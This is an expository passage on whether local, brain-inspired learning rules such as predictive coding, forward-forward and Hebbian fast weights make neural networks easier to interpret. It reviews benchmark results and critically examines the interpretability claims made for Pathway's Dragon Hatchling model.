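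Real local rules only approximate backpropagation, so in practice the two networks will differ, but nothing in the approximations suggests that the difference would make a network easier to interpret. In the chain, predictive coding differs from backpropagation by a scale factor that depends on the size of the output weights, while feedback alignment differs because it uses random feedback weights. Neither has any connection with how many concepts a neuron responds to. Lillicrap and colleagues found that feedback alignment and backpropagation developed similar feature detectors on handwritten digits, as one would expect if the task and the architecture mostly determine which features a network learns.

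In a linear network, one hidden neuron might stand for "plural" and another for "past tense". If a rotation mixes the two, so that each neuron carries some of both, and the next layer's weights are adjusted to undo the mixing, the output and the loss stay the same. The energy of predictive coding also stays the same, because it is a sum of squared differences, which rotation preserves. Neither backpropagation nor predictive coding therefore favors separate neurons for the two features over mixed ones. In a nonlinear network, the function σ acts on each neuron separately and makes some arrangements better than others, but this happens under both rules.

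Rules that don't follow the gradient offer more hope of interpretability. In a variant of forward-forward that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, each layer has a group of neurons assigned to each category and learns to make the right group the most active. An observer can then say in advance what a group stands for. But this readability comes from the assignment, which an engineer could also impose on a network trained with backpropagation. Ordinary forward-forward also gives every layer a clear purpose, to separate real examples from false ones, but many different sets of neurons can serve that purpose. The layer's score, a sum of squared activities, can be the same whether activity is concentrated in one neuron or spread over a hundred.

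## What locally trained networks achieve, and whether they are easier to read

Researchers have tested local learning rules mostly on small images. According to *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), predictive coding researchers rarely compared results and kept to small experiments, so scale remained the field's most important open problem. They have since moved on to full-size photographs and small language models.

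### Predictive coding on photographs

The main obstacle has been depth. Salvatori and Forasassi put the limit for standard predictive coding networks at roughly seven layers. Beyond that, the energy concentrates near the output and the early layers receive almost no signal to learn from.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, traced the difficulty to two causes. The first is that wide or deep networks settle slowly. Their energy surface resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor, and steps small enough not to overshoot the sides make slow progress along the floor. If the sides curve a thousand times more sharply than the floor, settling takes on the order of a thousand steps. The valley also gets narrower as training goes on. The second cause, which also affects backpropagation, is that activity shrinks or grows a little at each layer, so over many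 layers it vanishes or explodes.

Their remedy deals only with vanishing and exploding activity. It multiplies the signal entering each layer by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth. This was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers to recognise handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing with competitive accuracy. But shallow networks also do well on both tasks, so the experiments show that very deep predictive coding networks can learn but don't yet show that they benefit from the depth. Deep networks also still have a very narrow valley, even when their activity is stable.

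Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a network with only ten layers, but on a much harder task. ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The right class was missing from their network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the test photographs, compared with 12.20% when the same network was trained with backpropagation. Its single best guess was wrong for 33.81%, compared with 32.35%. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a five-layer network came within about 0.2 percentage points of backpropagation. In these smaller tests, batch size and the choice of loss affected the results far more than the learning rule did.

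How these networks were trained bears on their interpretability. Predictive coding usually fixes the output at or near the target while the network settles, and the resulting updates don't in general follow the gradient of any loss. On the shrunken ImageNet, this did worse than most versions of equilibrium propagation, which nudges the output gently towards the target. The centred version did best and follows the true gradient most closely, but it requires each synapse to compare two resting states, which is less biologically plausible. Using a single nudge in a random direction avoids the comparison and raised the top-five error only to 14.02%.

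Predictive coding has scaled by approximating backpropagation's gradient more closely. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a theory of the brain or a training method for unusual hardware, but nearly identical updates will probably produce much the same neurons as backpropagation does.

### An audit of forward-forward

Forward-forward does not use a shared gradient, so it has a better chance of producing a different kind of network, but it also performs worse. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built an improved version to find out how far the method can go. Each layer computes goodness separately for different regions of the image, learns how strongly to scale these scores, and learns to predict the correct class from them through fixed random weights. A final classifier takes input from several layers at once. This network correctly classified 91.33%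 of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with about 59% for Hinton's original version. Chen lists a Hebbian network with competing neurons and a separate linear readout at 80.31%.

Chen then trained the same convolutional network with backpropagation, using the same recipe and an extra classifier at every layer. Backpropagation did better by 2.40 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.93 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The two datasets contain different photographs, which might also explain the wider gap, so Chen repeated the comparison using the 20 broad categories that CIFAR-100 provides for the same photographs. After 50 passes through the data, the gap was 7.99 points with the broad categories and 11.35 points with the fine ones. This suggests that forward-forward has particular difficulty with fine distinctions, although training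 was unfinished in both runs and the fine-label gap later fell by almost half.

On artificial data, the trend reversed. When a small random network supplied the labels, forward-forward was slightly behind backpropagation with five classes and 2 points ahead with fifty. Someone who tested only on such data would have expected forward-forward to overtake backpropagation as tasks grew.

On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset with full-size photographs, Chen's network reached 49.4% accuracy. A backpropagation network that learned its features without labels reached 75.6%, but it also had a different, deeper architecture. Chen lists a later forward-forward variant at 73.01%, so 49.4% is not the method's limit. On the full ImageNet, the best forward-forward result in Chen's comparison is 51.58%, while the predictive coding network of Kerjan and colleagues reached 66.19%. Because the networks differ,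 this is only a rough sign that learning rules scale better when their updates are close to the gradient.

Forward-forward's supporters also argue that it saves memory, since no layer has to keep its activity for a backward pass. Chen tested this on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Forward-forward used 7.90 GB and processed 138 images a second. With the common technique of splitting each batch in two and adding up the updates, backpropagation used 4.18 GB and processed 157 images a second. Backpropagation fell behind only without such techniques, when it overflowed the card's memory.

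In the matched comparison, Chen's two networks differ in whether errors cross between layers, what each layer is trained to do, and whether the weights that read out each layer are learned or random. Chen acknowledges that the experiment can't show which of these differences accounts for the gap. This weakness also affects the comparison of the networks' readability.

### Language models

There is much less evidence on language. An early attempt, *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (Launay, Poli and colleagues, 2020), trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through a separate random matrix instead of passing it back one layer at a time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 30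 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens.

Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 29.8. Sending random feedback to each transformer block, with backpropagation inside the block, gave 52.0, and sending it to each layer inside the blocks gave 93.3. Before the optimiser was retuned, the two random-feedback versions had scored 95.0 and 182. The shallow baseline was above 400, so the models had learned a good deal, but perplexity rose substantially with each step away from backpropagation. Even the strictest version still used backpropagation for the token embeddings and attention's value weights. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, have since used the method to train a transformer on film dialogue with optical hardware, and *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable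 Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) is a recent attempt to scale it up.

Early language models trained with predictive coding were very small. *Meta predictive learning model of languages in neural circuits* (2023) describes a recurrent network that predicts tokens, and calls it a toy model. *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (2022) reports on a transformer with one block and one attention head, trained on 200,000 examples. Standard predictive coding assumes Gaussian errors, which suits transformers badly because their attention and output layers produce probabilities. With an energy function designed for probabilities, the model's test perplexity did not differ significantly from that of a transformer trained with backpropagation. Both models predicted poorly, assigning "child" a probability of less than 1% after "I've been dreaming about this since I was a".

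Salvatori and Forasassi ran the largest test so far. They avoided the depth limit by using a single transformer block that feeds its output back into itself until its activity settles. Their model, trained with predictive coding, has 8.7 million parameters and learned from 48.1 million tokens. It reached a perplexity of 12.96 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model, and 110.83 on WikiText-103. A comparison model trained on the exact gradient reached 13.33 and 112.59. The difference on TinyStories is smaller than the variation between runs, but predictive coding did slightly better on WikiText-103 in all three runs.

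The comparison model, however, was the same looped block rather than an ordinary transformer, and its gradient was calculated directly from how the resting state would shift if the weights changed. The result therefore shows that predictive coding can replace the exact gradient in this architecture, but not that the architecture is competitive. Both models also had restrictions to keep the loop stable, such as a cap on how much each weight matrix can amplify its input. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) reports a perplexity of 21.09 on WikiText-103 for an ordinary transformer after the same number of training steps. That model is eight times larger, reads four times as much context and uses a different vocabulary, so the two perplexities are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

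It is also debatable how local the training was. After the output is nudged, a transformer block is slow to settle in the ordinary way, so Salvatori and Forasassi moved it to the new resting state with a single step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the energy as well as its slope. Computing that step took 150 inner iterations on TinyStories and 400 on WikiText-103, where training had stalled with 150. A training run took 1.8 hours on TinyStories and 3.8 hours on WikiText-103, while the comparison model took a quarter of an hour on either.

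In principle, each iteration needs only messages between neighbouring layers, because every term of the energy links neighbours. But the step size depends on an estimate of the sharpest curvature across the whole batch, which could not be available at a single synapse, and no synapse can change until hundreds of iterations have run. So although the final weight change is local, the procedure that supplies its signals is much harder to imagine in cortex.

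### Weights that look like pictures

These results do not show whether the networks are easier to understand. The most visible evidence that they might be is pictures of their weights. In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2018), the hidden neurons compete over each image. The neuron with the strongest response moves its weights towards the image, and a runner-up moves its weights away. On handwritten digits, the features this rule learned were as good as those from end-to-end backpropagation. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) includes a picture of the weights that a biologically plausible rule learned from CIFAR-100, and they resemble prototypes of the training images. According to the survey, very few studies had discussed the interpretability of training algorithms.

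Competition is enough to explain the resemblance. In the simplest version of such a rule, only the winning neuron learns, and its weights w move towards the image x:

Δw ∝ x − w

Over many images, these changes cancel out only when w equals the average of the images that the neuron wins. If it wins three images in which a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, its weight for that pixel settles around 0.8. The average of many similar 3s looks like a blurred 3. The k-means algorithm, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, computes the same kind of average, though it was not modelled on the brain. Competition gives each neuron its own prototype, because without it, several stabilised Hebbian neurons that see the same images would all tend towards the same principal component.

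It is unclear how much of this would apply to a language model. A neuron in the first layer of an image network has one weight for each pixel, so its weights form a picture. A feed-forward neuron in a transformer takes as input a list of learned numbers that mean nothing on their own, so printing its weights would show nothing recognisable.

A prototype is also not always the feature a task needs. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that an earlier rule, included for comparison, stores complete images. The paper's own Hebbian-type rule still performs slightly worse than backpropagation, even with an output layer trained by backpropagation. The paper's explanation is that correlation-based rules can't strengthen the synapses at the borders of the digits, where the digits differ most. The central pixels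 are less useful for telling digits apart because many digits share them. A neuron can therefore look clear to a human because it has learned the typical image rather than the features that distinguish one digit from another.

### Sparse groups in forward-forward networks

Forward-forward provides more direct evidence and the most useful control. *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tosato et al., 2025) found that each category of image can activate its own small group of neurons, while the rest of the layer stays nearly silent. Standard backpropagation doesn't typically produce such groups. In the control, however, networks trained with backpropagation on forward-forward's objective could also develop this sparse pattern. The objective can therefore produce the groups without the local rule, so the groups alone don't show that the brain-inspired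 learning rule makes a network easier to read.

*A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports that the intermediate layers of forward-forward networks often contain information that is useful for classification but missing from the last layer. The same happens in networks trained with backpropagation if they use a goodness loss.

The goodness score does not itself favour sparse activity, but the updates suggest why it appears. Suppose that a real and a false example contain the same image with different labels, so that their inputs overlap heavily. Let both inputs have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, hold the layer's probability p at one half for both, and use a learning rate of 0.2. After one update on each, a neuron's response to the real example has changed by

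0.1 × (response to the real example) − 0.08 × (response to the false example)

A neuron that starts with responses of 0.6 to the real example and 0.3 to the false one rises to 0.636 on the real example. A neuron that starts with 0.2 and 0.5 falls to 0.18 on the real example, and eventually goes silent on it if the updates continue. Fewer neurons therefore remain active on the real example, because those that respond mainly to false examples go silent. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) derives conditions under which activity becomes sparser, and tests them on a layer of 2,000 neurons learning handwritten digits. For most of training, activity became sparser after an update for more than half of the examples in a batch, both real and false.

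How sparse the activity becomes depends on the version. *A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (2024) measures it with the Hoyer score, which for n neurons with activities y is

(√n − Σ|y_j| / √(Σ y_j²)) / (√n − 1)

The score is 0 when all neurons are equally active and 1 when only one is active. Ordinary forward-forward scored above 0.9 on only one of four image collections, while the symmetric variant scored above 0.97 on real examples. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, a score of 0.9 would correspond to about 29 equally active neurons, and 0.97 to about 5.

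A higher score does not necessarily mean a more readable layer. Ordinary forward-forward spread activity evenly across the layer, with different inputs activating different neurons. In the symmetric variant, a few neurons accounted for almost all the activity. If the same few neurons respond to every input, the layer is sparse, but each of those neurons has to represent many different things instead of something specific.

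The category groups are also easy to name because the experimenters had already sorted the images into categories and knew what to look for. In the usual forward-forward set-up, the label is part of the input, so a neuron that seems to recognise the digit 3 might partly be responding to the label. A language model has no short list of categories for its neurons to match, and its input doesn't include the right answer.

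### The comparison that is missing

No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of how readable the neurons are in language models that differ only in their learning rule. Launay and colleagues warned in 2020 that much of what researchers know about interpretability comes from networks trained with backpropagation and needs checking for other methods. One of their plots shows the activity of a hidden layer in a network for classifying scientific papers, with a cluster for each class. The clusters show that the layer as a whole separates the classes, which it could do even if every neuron responded to a mixture of them. Salvatori and Forasassi recorded how many passes around the loop each token needed (typically 6 to 11 on WikiText-103), but not what the neurons respond to. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) uses "interpretable" to describe learning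 from local goals stated in terms of information theory. Researchers can know a neuron's goal in that sense without knowing which concept it represents.

Training details may affect how easy a network is to read. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied small networks on tasks where the natural features are known, so that one can count the neurons that respond to a single feature. Networks trained on the same task reached nearly the same loss with very different numbers of these neurons. A higher learning rate, or negative biases at the start, gave more single-feature neurons and a slightly lower loss. These changes are not brain-like, but they show that two networks can perform about equally well and still differ in readability because of how they were trained. The small errors in a local rule's gradient could therefore affect readability too, though nobody has shown that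 they would improve it.

A first test would take little work because Salvatori and Forasassi's two language models are already well matched. They have the same architecture, initialisation, data and optimiser, and almost the same perplexity. Each has 1,536 feed-forward neurons, few enough for another model to label every one and for researchers to check the labels on fresh text. But both models follow nearly the same gradient, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about learning rules that depart from it.

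A more informative experiment would train four transformers of the same size. Two would learn to predict the next token, one with backpropagation and one with a local rule that approximates it. The other two would have a forward-forward objective at every layer, with real and corrupted text as examples, and errors could cross between layers in only one of them. If both models with the layer objective had more readable neurons than both next-token models, the objective would explain the difference. If the local model in each pair was more readable, the learning rule would explain it. Hebbian rules with competing neurons would need a separate control, a backpropagation network with the same competition built in. Each model would also need an untrained copy, since labels can score well even on random weights. Five runs of each of the four models would take about three days on one graphics processor,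 if they were no slower than the WikiText-103 runs of Salvatori and Forasassi.

Matching the models' performance would be the hard part. The layer-objective models would probably predict text less well, so their neurons might be simpler only because the models had learned less. Researchers could equalise perplexity by stopping the stronger models early, but a half-trained network may have different features from a finished one. They could also shrink the stronger models, but that would force each neuron to represent more concepts. They would therefore have to try both and check whether the models' interpretability ranking stayed the same.

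## Hebbian memory inside language models

The Hebbian rule can store associations even though it doesn't solve credit assignment, because recalling one pattern from another only requires stronger connections between the two. Some language models use the rule this way while processing text. Besides the weights fixed by training, they have fast weights, which the rule changes at every token to keep a record of the current text.

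### A memory made of connections

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace fast weights to proposals from the 1980s. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to produce the weight changes of another, and several recent alternatives to the transformer follow the same plan. For each token, the fixed weights compute a key k, a value v and a query q, as in a transformer. The model adds the product of the value and the key to a matrix W, which starts at zero, and then multiplies W by the query to get an output:

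W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

The connection from input j to output i changes by v_i · k_j, a product of one signal from each side, as in the Hebbian rule. But v_i comes from the fixed weights and may differ from y_i, the actual activity of output i. Irie and Gershman therefore call the rule "Hebbian-like".

Because W is a sum of such products, the output is

y_t = Σ_τ v_τ (k_τ · q_t)

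where τ runs over all tokens so far and the dot measures how well a key matches the query. Each stored value contributes in proportion to that match. A transformer's attention does almost the same, except that it first passes the matches through a function called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them and makes the weights add up to one. Without softmax, attention and fast weights give exactly the same output. This simplified attention is called linear attention, because its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. (Many versions also apply a simple function to the keys and queries, and some divide by the sum of the matches.)

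However, the two forms store different things. A transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. W has a fixed size, so it can't keep them all separately when the text is long.

### Interference and the delta rule

Suppose a text mentions that Anna lives in Oslo and Ben in Lima. Let the keys stand for the people and the values for the cities, with Anna's key at (1, 0) and Ben's at (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. After both sentences the memory is

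W = v₁ (1, 0) + v₂ (0.6, 0.8)

Querying the memory with Anna's key returns v₁ + 0.6 v₂, which is Oslo mixed with some of Lima. Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this mixing completely, and a two-dimensional space can hold only two such keys.

Softmax can reduce the mixing if the model learns to make its query vectors longer. With matches of 1 and 0.6, softmax gives Oslo 60% of the weight and Lima 40%. If the query is ten times longer, the matches become 10 and 6, and Oslo gets 98%. In linear attention, a longer query multiplies both parts equally, so the proportions stay the same. This is one reason why, as Irie and Gershman report, transformers remain much better at retrieving exact details, even though the best fast-weight models compete with them on average across many language tasks.

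A better way of writing to the memory also helps. The delta rule first checks what the memory already returns for the new key, and stores only the difference:

W_t = W_{t−1} + η (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

η is a learning rate, which the model can set separately for each token. With η = 1, Ben's key already returns 0.6 v₁ after Anna's sentence, so the rule stores v₂ − 0.6 v₁ under Ben's key. Querying with Ben's key then returns exactly v₂, but querying with Anna's key returns 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂, so recall of the older fact is slightly worse than before. If the text repeats both facts, Anna's key returns 0.87 v₁ + 0.22 v₂, and further repetition removes the rest of the error.

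The additive rule handles repetition badly. If the text gives Anna's address twice, the additive rule stores 2v₁, whereas under the delta rule the error is zero the second time and the memory doesn't change. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the stored and the desired value, the same calculation as for the last weight in a small network. It needs no backward pass, because the error is measured at the output of the connections being changed. Irie and Gershman report that models with the delta rule consistently outperform those with the additive rule in language modelling and several other tasks. Other models let old entries fade, which makes room for new ones but loses old facts whether or not they still matter.

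In all these models, the fixed weights determine the keys and values, and backpropagation usually trains those weights. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing that training to evolution, and the changes in fast weights to learning within an animal's lifetime. They offer a possible mapping onto receptors at real synapses, but call it speculative.

### How Dragon Hatchling works

Dragon Hatchling (BDH), which the company Pathway presented in September 2025, turns fast weights into a model of neurons and synapses. Each of its n neurons has two activities, x and y, neither of which can be negative. The neurons have two sets of fixed connections, G_x and G_y, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory part, and a changing set σ that serves as the memory. Leaving out normalisation, each layer works in three steps:

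read the fixed connections: x ← x + (G_x y)⁺

write to the memory: σ ← σ + y xᵀ

read the memory: y ← (G_y σ x)⁺ ⊙ x

The raised plus sign sets negative numbers to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two activities of each neuron. The last step uses the memory from earlier tokens and the new x, so a neuron has a positive y only if the memory supports it and its x is positive. The model repeats the three steps in each layer, with the same fixed connections but a separate memory.

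In terms of attention, x is both the key and the query, and y is the value. The memory uses the additive rule, not the delta rule, although the model also rotates old entries and weakens them with distance. Since x and y are both activities of neurons in the network, the update looks more like biological Hebbian learning than the general fast-weight rule does.

The timing is less like biology. The y in the update comes from the previous layer and the x from the next one. When the model later reads σ, the signal travels from the x neuron to the y neuron, so the receiving neuron was active first. A rule sensitive to spike timing would weaken such a synapse instead of strengthening it. (In their list of local rules, Kosowski and colleagues put the two neurons the other way round from their equations.)

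Because the keys are positive, their dot products are never negative, so matches with unrelated keys can't cancel each other out. Sparse activity compensates by keeping these matches small. If two keys each activate a random 5% of the neurons equally strongly, their match is only about 0.05 of a perfect one, and querying the first returns roughly v₁ + 0.05 v₂. With 20 unrelated facts in memory, the unwanted contributions have a total weight of about 1, although the values may partly cancel. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that a layer of n neurons can distinguish between √n and n facts, ignoring constants and logarithms, and that the higher figure requires keys that are only weakly related. With 32,768 neurons, √n is about 181.

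### The version that runs on graphics processors

Storing every possible connection would be very expensive. A network of 32,768 neurons has more than a billion ordered pairs, so G_x, G_y and each layer's σ would all need more than a billion entries. Kosowski and colleagues therefore trained a compressed version, BDH-GPU. It replaces the fixed connections with products of thin matrices:

G_x = D_x E and G_y = D_y E

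E compresses the activity of all n neurons into 256 numbers, and D_x and D_y expand these back to n. The three matrices, each 32,768 by 256, contain about 25 million weights, nearly the whole model. The model compresses its memory in the same way, storing 256 numbers for each neuron in each layer instead of a separate strength for each of the neuron's 32,768 synapses.

This changes what "local" means. In the graph version, each neuron sends signals along its own connections, whereas in the compressed version all neurons contribute to, and receive, a single message of 256 numbers. Kosowski and colleagues compare the first arrangement to communication by wire and the second to radio. They prove that the graph version can reproduce the compressed one with a similar number of parameters, except for where the normalisation goes. But their language experiments all use the compressed version, so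 they don't show that the more brain-like graph version can be trained to the same standard.

### Performance

Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH rivals transformers with the 2019 GPT-2 architecture at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their best-documented comparison covers 25 million to 800 million parameters. All the models processed European Parliament proceedings one byte at a time, with English sentences followed by Polish or Czech translations, or the reverse. The transformer could attend to its last 4,096 stored keys and values, and the researchers tuned its regularisation separately at each size.

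BDH-GPU improved with size much as the transformer did. The version that matched the transformer at every size adds a gating mechanism that controls the memory and a way of combining the predictions of all layers. The interpretability experiments used the simpler architecture, so the best performance and the clearest synapses may not have come from the same model.

The training set was also small for models of this size. Each model trained on 380 megabytes of text about three times over, for a total of 1.2 billion bytes, or only 1.5 bytes per parameter for the largest model. Performance therefore depends heavily on how well a model learns from scarce data, which Kosowski and colleagues list as one of BDH's strengths. The results show that a model with a Hebbian memory can compete with a transformer on this task, but they give little indication of how the two would compare if trained on the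 far larger datasets used for current commercial models.

Kosowski and colleagues conclude that Hebbian learning is plausibly needed for reasoning at the scale of the brain, and sufficient when combined with neural circuits. Their results support the claim that it is sufficient, at least for the language tasks they tested and with fixed weights from backpropagation. But the transformer did about as well by simply storing its keys and values, so the results can't support the claim that Hebbian learning is needed.

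### The currency synapse

Pathway presents interpretability as a consequence of BDH's architecture. The most specific evidence concerns individual synapses in a model with 49,152 neurons and eight layers, trained on parliamentary text in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Because the running model stores only compressed memories, Kosowski and colleagues had to reconstruct σ from the neurons' activity. They did this for one of the four heads (groups of neurons) in layer 5 and removed negative and very small entries.

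They then searched for synapses whose strength differed between sentences about a chosen concept and other sentences. One synapse became stronger after the names of currencies, and another after the names of countries. In their examples, the currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". These phrases share few letter sequences, so the synapse probably responds to more than spelling.

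For a fresh test, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. They compared each currency sentence with each politics sentence, for 2,500 pairs in all. The currency sentence had the higher synapse value in 94.7% of pairs, counting ties as half (Mann–Whitney U = 2,368). A result this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁴ tests.

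Kosowski and colleagues also give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, which measures the same separation on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual formula gives a slightly higher figure:

2 × 2,368 / 2,500 − 1 = 0.894

They don't explain the difference, but either value indicates a strong, though imperfect, effect. The abstract describes synapses that strengthen "whenever" the model meets a specific concept, but the politics sentence had the higher value in about 5% of the pairs.

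The fresh test makes it very unlikely that this synapse appeared selective by chance, but it is less certain what the synapse represents. The comparison sentences were about politics and did not mention currencies, so a synapse that responded to money, trade or exchange rates in general could also have passed. A stricter test would include sentences about budgets and prices that name no currency. Kosowski and colleagues report no equivalent test for the country synapse.

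These examples also do not show how readable the model is as a whole. Each head has 12,288 neurons, which form about 151 million ordered pairs. Searching that many candidates for a few that match a chosen concept would probably turn up some good ones even if nearly all the others were unintelligible. Estimating the share of synapses that are readable would require a random sample.

A synapse can also be easier to interpret than the neurons it joins, because it changes only when both are active. Suppose one neuron responds to currencies and fishing quotas, and another to currencies and airports. The synapse between them will strengthen mainly when the text mentions a currency, even though each neuron also responds to something else. If each neuron were active on a random 5% of tokens, both would be active on only 0.25%. The product of two ambiguous signals can therefore look very selective,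 and a large network contains an enormous number of such products to choose from.

This would be an advantage for interpretability if the model stored and used each synapse separately, but in this experiment it kept 256 numbers for each neuron in place of 49,152 synapse strengths. Very many sets of strengths would therefore produce exactly the same behaviour. The currency synapse is a record of what two neurons did earlier in the text. To show that this record affects the model's predictions, researchers would have to remove its contribution from the compressed memory and check whether the model got worse at predicting text about currencies. Kosowski and colleagues report no such ablation.

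Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model and on an ordinary transformer with linear attention would show whether BDH is responsible for the currency entry. The transformer's fast weights are also sums of products, so they could contain such an entry too.

### Quiet neurons

The abstract of the BDH paper also links interpretability to sparse activity. Training did not penalize activity, so the sparsity comes from the architecture, in particular from setting negative activities to zero. Kosowski and colleagues say that about 5% of neurons are typically active, but they apply this figure to x in one passage and only to y elsewhere. The difference matters because x serves as the key, so its sparsity determines how much memories interfere with one another.

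One experiment measured how activity changes in a separate model with 65,536 neurons and four layers, trained on a single artificial task. Each sequence started with the same 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated so that it appeared eight times in a row. The model couldn't predict the word when it first appeared, but could copy it from memory after that. In the second layer, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the neurons (about 2,600 to 4,900) were active (non-zero y) while the model was memorising the word, compared with about 2.5% (about 1,600) during the repetitions. The change was largest among neurons whose stored entries rotate slowly, which suits them to keeping information over long stretches of text.

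An engineer could use this as a rough indicator of when the input is new to the model. But it doesn't show what the active neurons represent, and 1,600 neurons are still far too many to inspect at every letter. The task was also unusually clear-cut, because each letter was either almost random or fully predictable. Predictability in ordinary text varies across the whole range between these extremes, and the experiment doesn't show how closely neuron activity would follow it.

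### The modular graph

Kosowski and colleagues trained a 24-million-parameter model five times from different starting points and examined its fixed connections using the matrix D_x E, which describes how strongly each neuron excites or inhibits every other. They divided the neurons by head, which split the matrix into 16 blocks. In all five models, 12 blocks had the expected mixture of random-looking weights and a tail of unusually strong positive ones. The other four appeared to be mainly inhibitory.

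The researchers analyzed one block in detail, which they chose as representative. It connects 8,192 neurons to each other and has about 67 million entries. Keeping only weights of at least 1.2 leaves 46,820 connections, or 0.07% of the total, with an average of fewer than six outgoing connections per neuron. A few neurons have far more connections than the rest.

Newman modularity measures how strongly the neurons form groups. It is the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected if each neuron kept its number of connections but chose its partners at random. With two equally connected groups, chance would put 50% of the connections within groups, so if 90% fall there, the modularity is 0.4. In BDH, modularity was highest with a threshold of about 1.0 and stayed nearly constant even when the graph had more than a million connections. In random graphs and random products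 of thin matrices, it quickly fell to zero, so the structure in BDH came from training and not just from the compression.

The result shows structural modularity. Kosowski and colleagues didn't report what the groups do, or whether removing one would harm one ability and spare the others. They also didn't run the model with only the strong connections. The other 99.93% of the entries are individually weak but may matter a great deal together, so the clean graph could be a poor summary of the computation. In the weight-sparse transformer of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the missing connections have zero weight while the model runs.

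An experiment on merging models comes closer to testing function. The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish, then trained one copy further on English and French and another on English and Portuguese. They put the neurons of both copies into a single network and averaged the few weights that didn't belong to particular neurons, with no further training. If the neurons represented separate concepts, the merged model should have kept the abilities of both copies.

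The merged model did so only when translating into English. From French into English, its prediction loss was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the French specialist. From English into French, its loss was 0.77, compared with 0.31 for the specialist, and it mixed French, Spanish and Portuguese words in the same sentence. Kosowski and colleagues see the experiment as a sign that the model keeps concepts apart. The results fit that interpretation for the shared task of understanding the three languages, but not for producing them. A little further training restored the lost abilities, which suggests that merging produced a good starting point for training rather than a finished model.

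### What backpropagation contributes

All of BDH's fixed weights came from backpropagation through time with a standard optimiser. The model processed 2,048 bytes at a time, and errors could travel backwards through that whole stretch, including through the memory. A bad prediction could therefore change the weights that had determined how the model stored a word hundreds of letters earlier.

In a preliminary experiment, Kosowski and colleagues stopped errors from travelling back through the stored keys and values. Errors could still pass backwards through the layers at the current letter, so this wasn't local learning. The model learned a good deal about language, but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. Even with a source sentence to translate from, its loss on English text was between 0.75 and 1.05. A normally trained model scored about 0.35 with a useful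 source sentence and about 0.65 without one.

A likely explanation is that the Hebbian rule stores whatever keys and values it receives, but doesn't affect whether they will be useful later. To translate "livre", the model must have stored it under a key that matches the query it will produce when it reaches "pound". Backpropagation through time can adjust the stored key when the match fails. Without it, the model can improve its queries directly, but can improve its keys only through the activity x that they share with the queries. The researchers hadn't adapted the model to training without backpropagation through time, so a better version might recover some of the lost performance.

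They suggest that the brain could gradually transfer useful changes from short-term synaptic memory into lasting connections, but they don't propose a specific rule for this transfer. Such a rule would have to solve the credit assignment problem, which backpropagation solves in their model. Even the currency synapse probably gets most of its selectivity from the trained weights, which made both neurons respond to currencies.

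### Later results

Pathway has since used BDH to solve puzzles. One system solves Sudoku by revising its answer until it satisfies the rules. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model for ARC-AGI-1, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a change to a grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model stores the examples in a changing memory, then computes an answer over several steps without writing out any reasoning. Its weights stay fixed while it solves a puzzle.

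BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway (2026) gives 29.4% in its announcement. A low-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost, or about 11 times after a later price cut. However, BDH-CQ is a specialised system trained mainly on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general one.

Some further tests concern memory more directly. In one, the examples assigned each colour a new colour, and the model had to apply the same substitutions to other sequences. It got all 96 answers right with two to eight substitutions to remember, so interference was not a problem at that scale. In another, it had to recolour cells inside several nested frames. When the examples had at most four frames, it solved 19 of 24 puzzles with five. After Engdahl and colleagues included one example with five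 frames, it solved all 24. Sorting eight bars by length was harder, and a matching example raised the score only from 0 to 13 out of 24.

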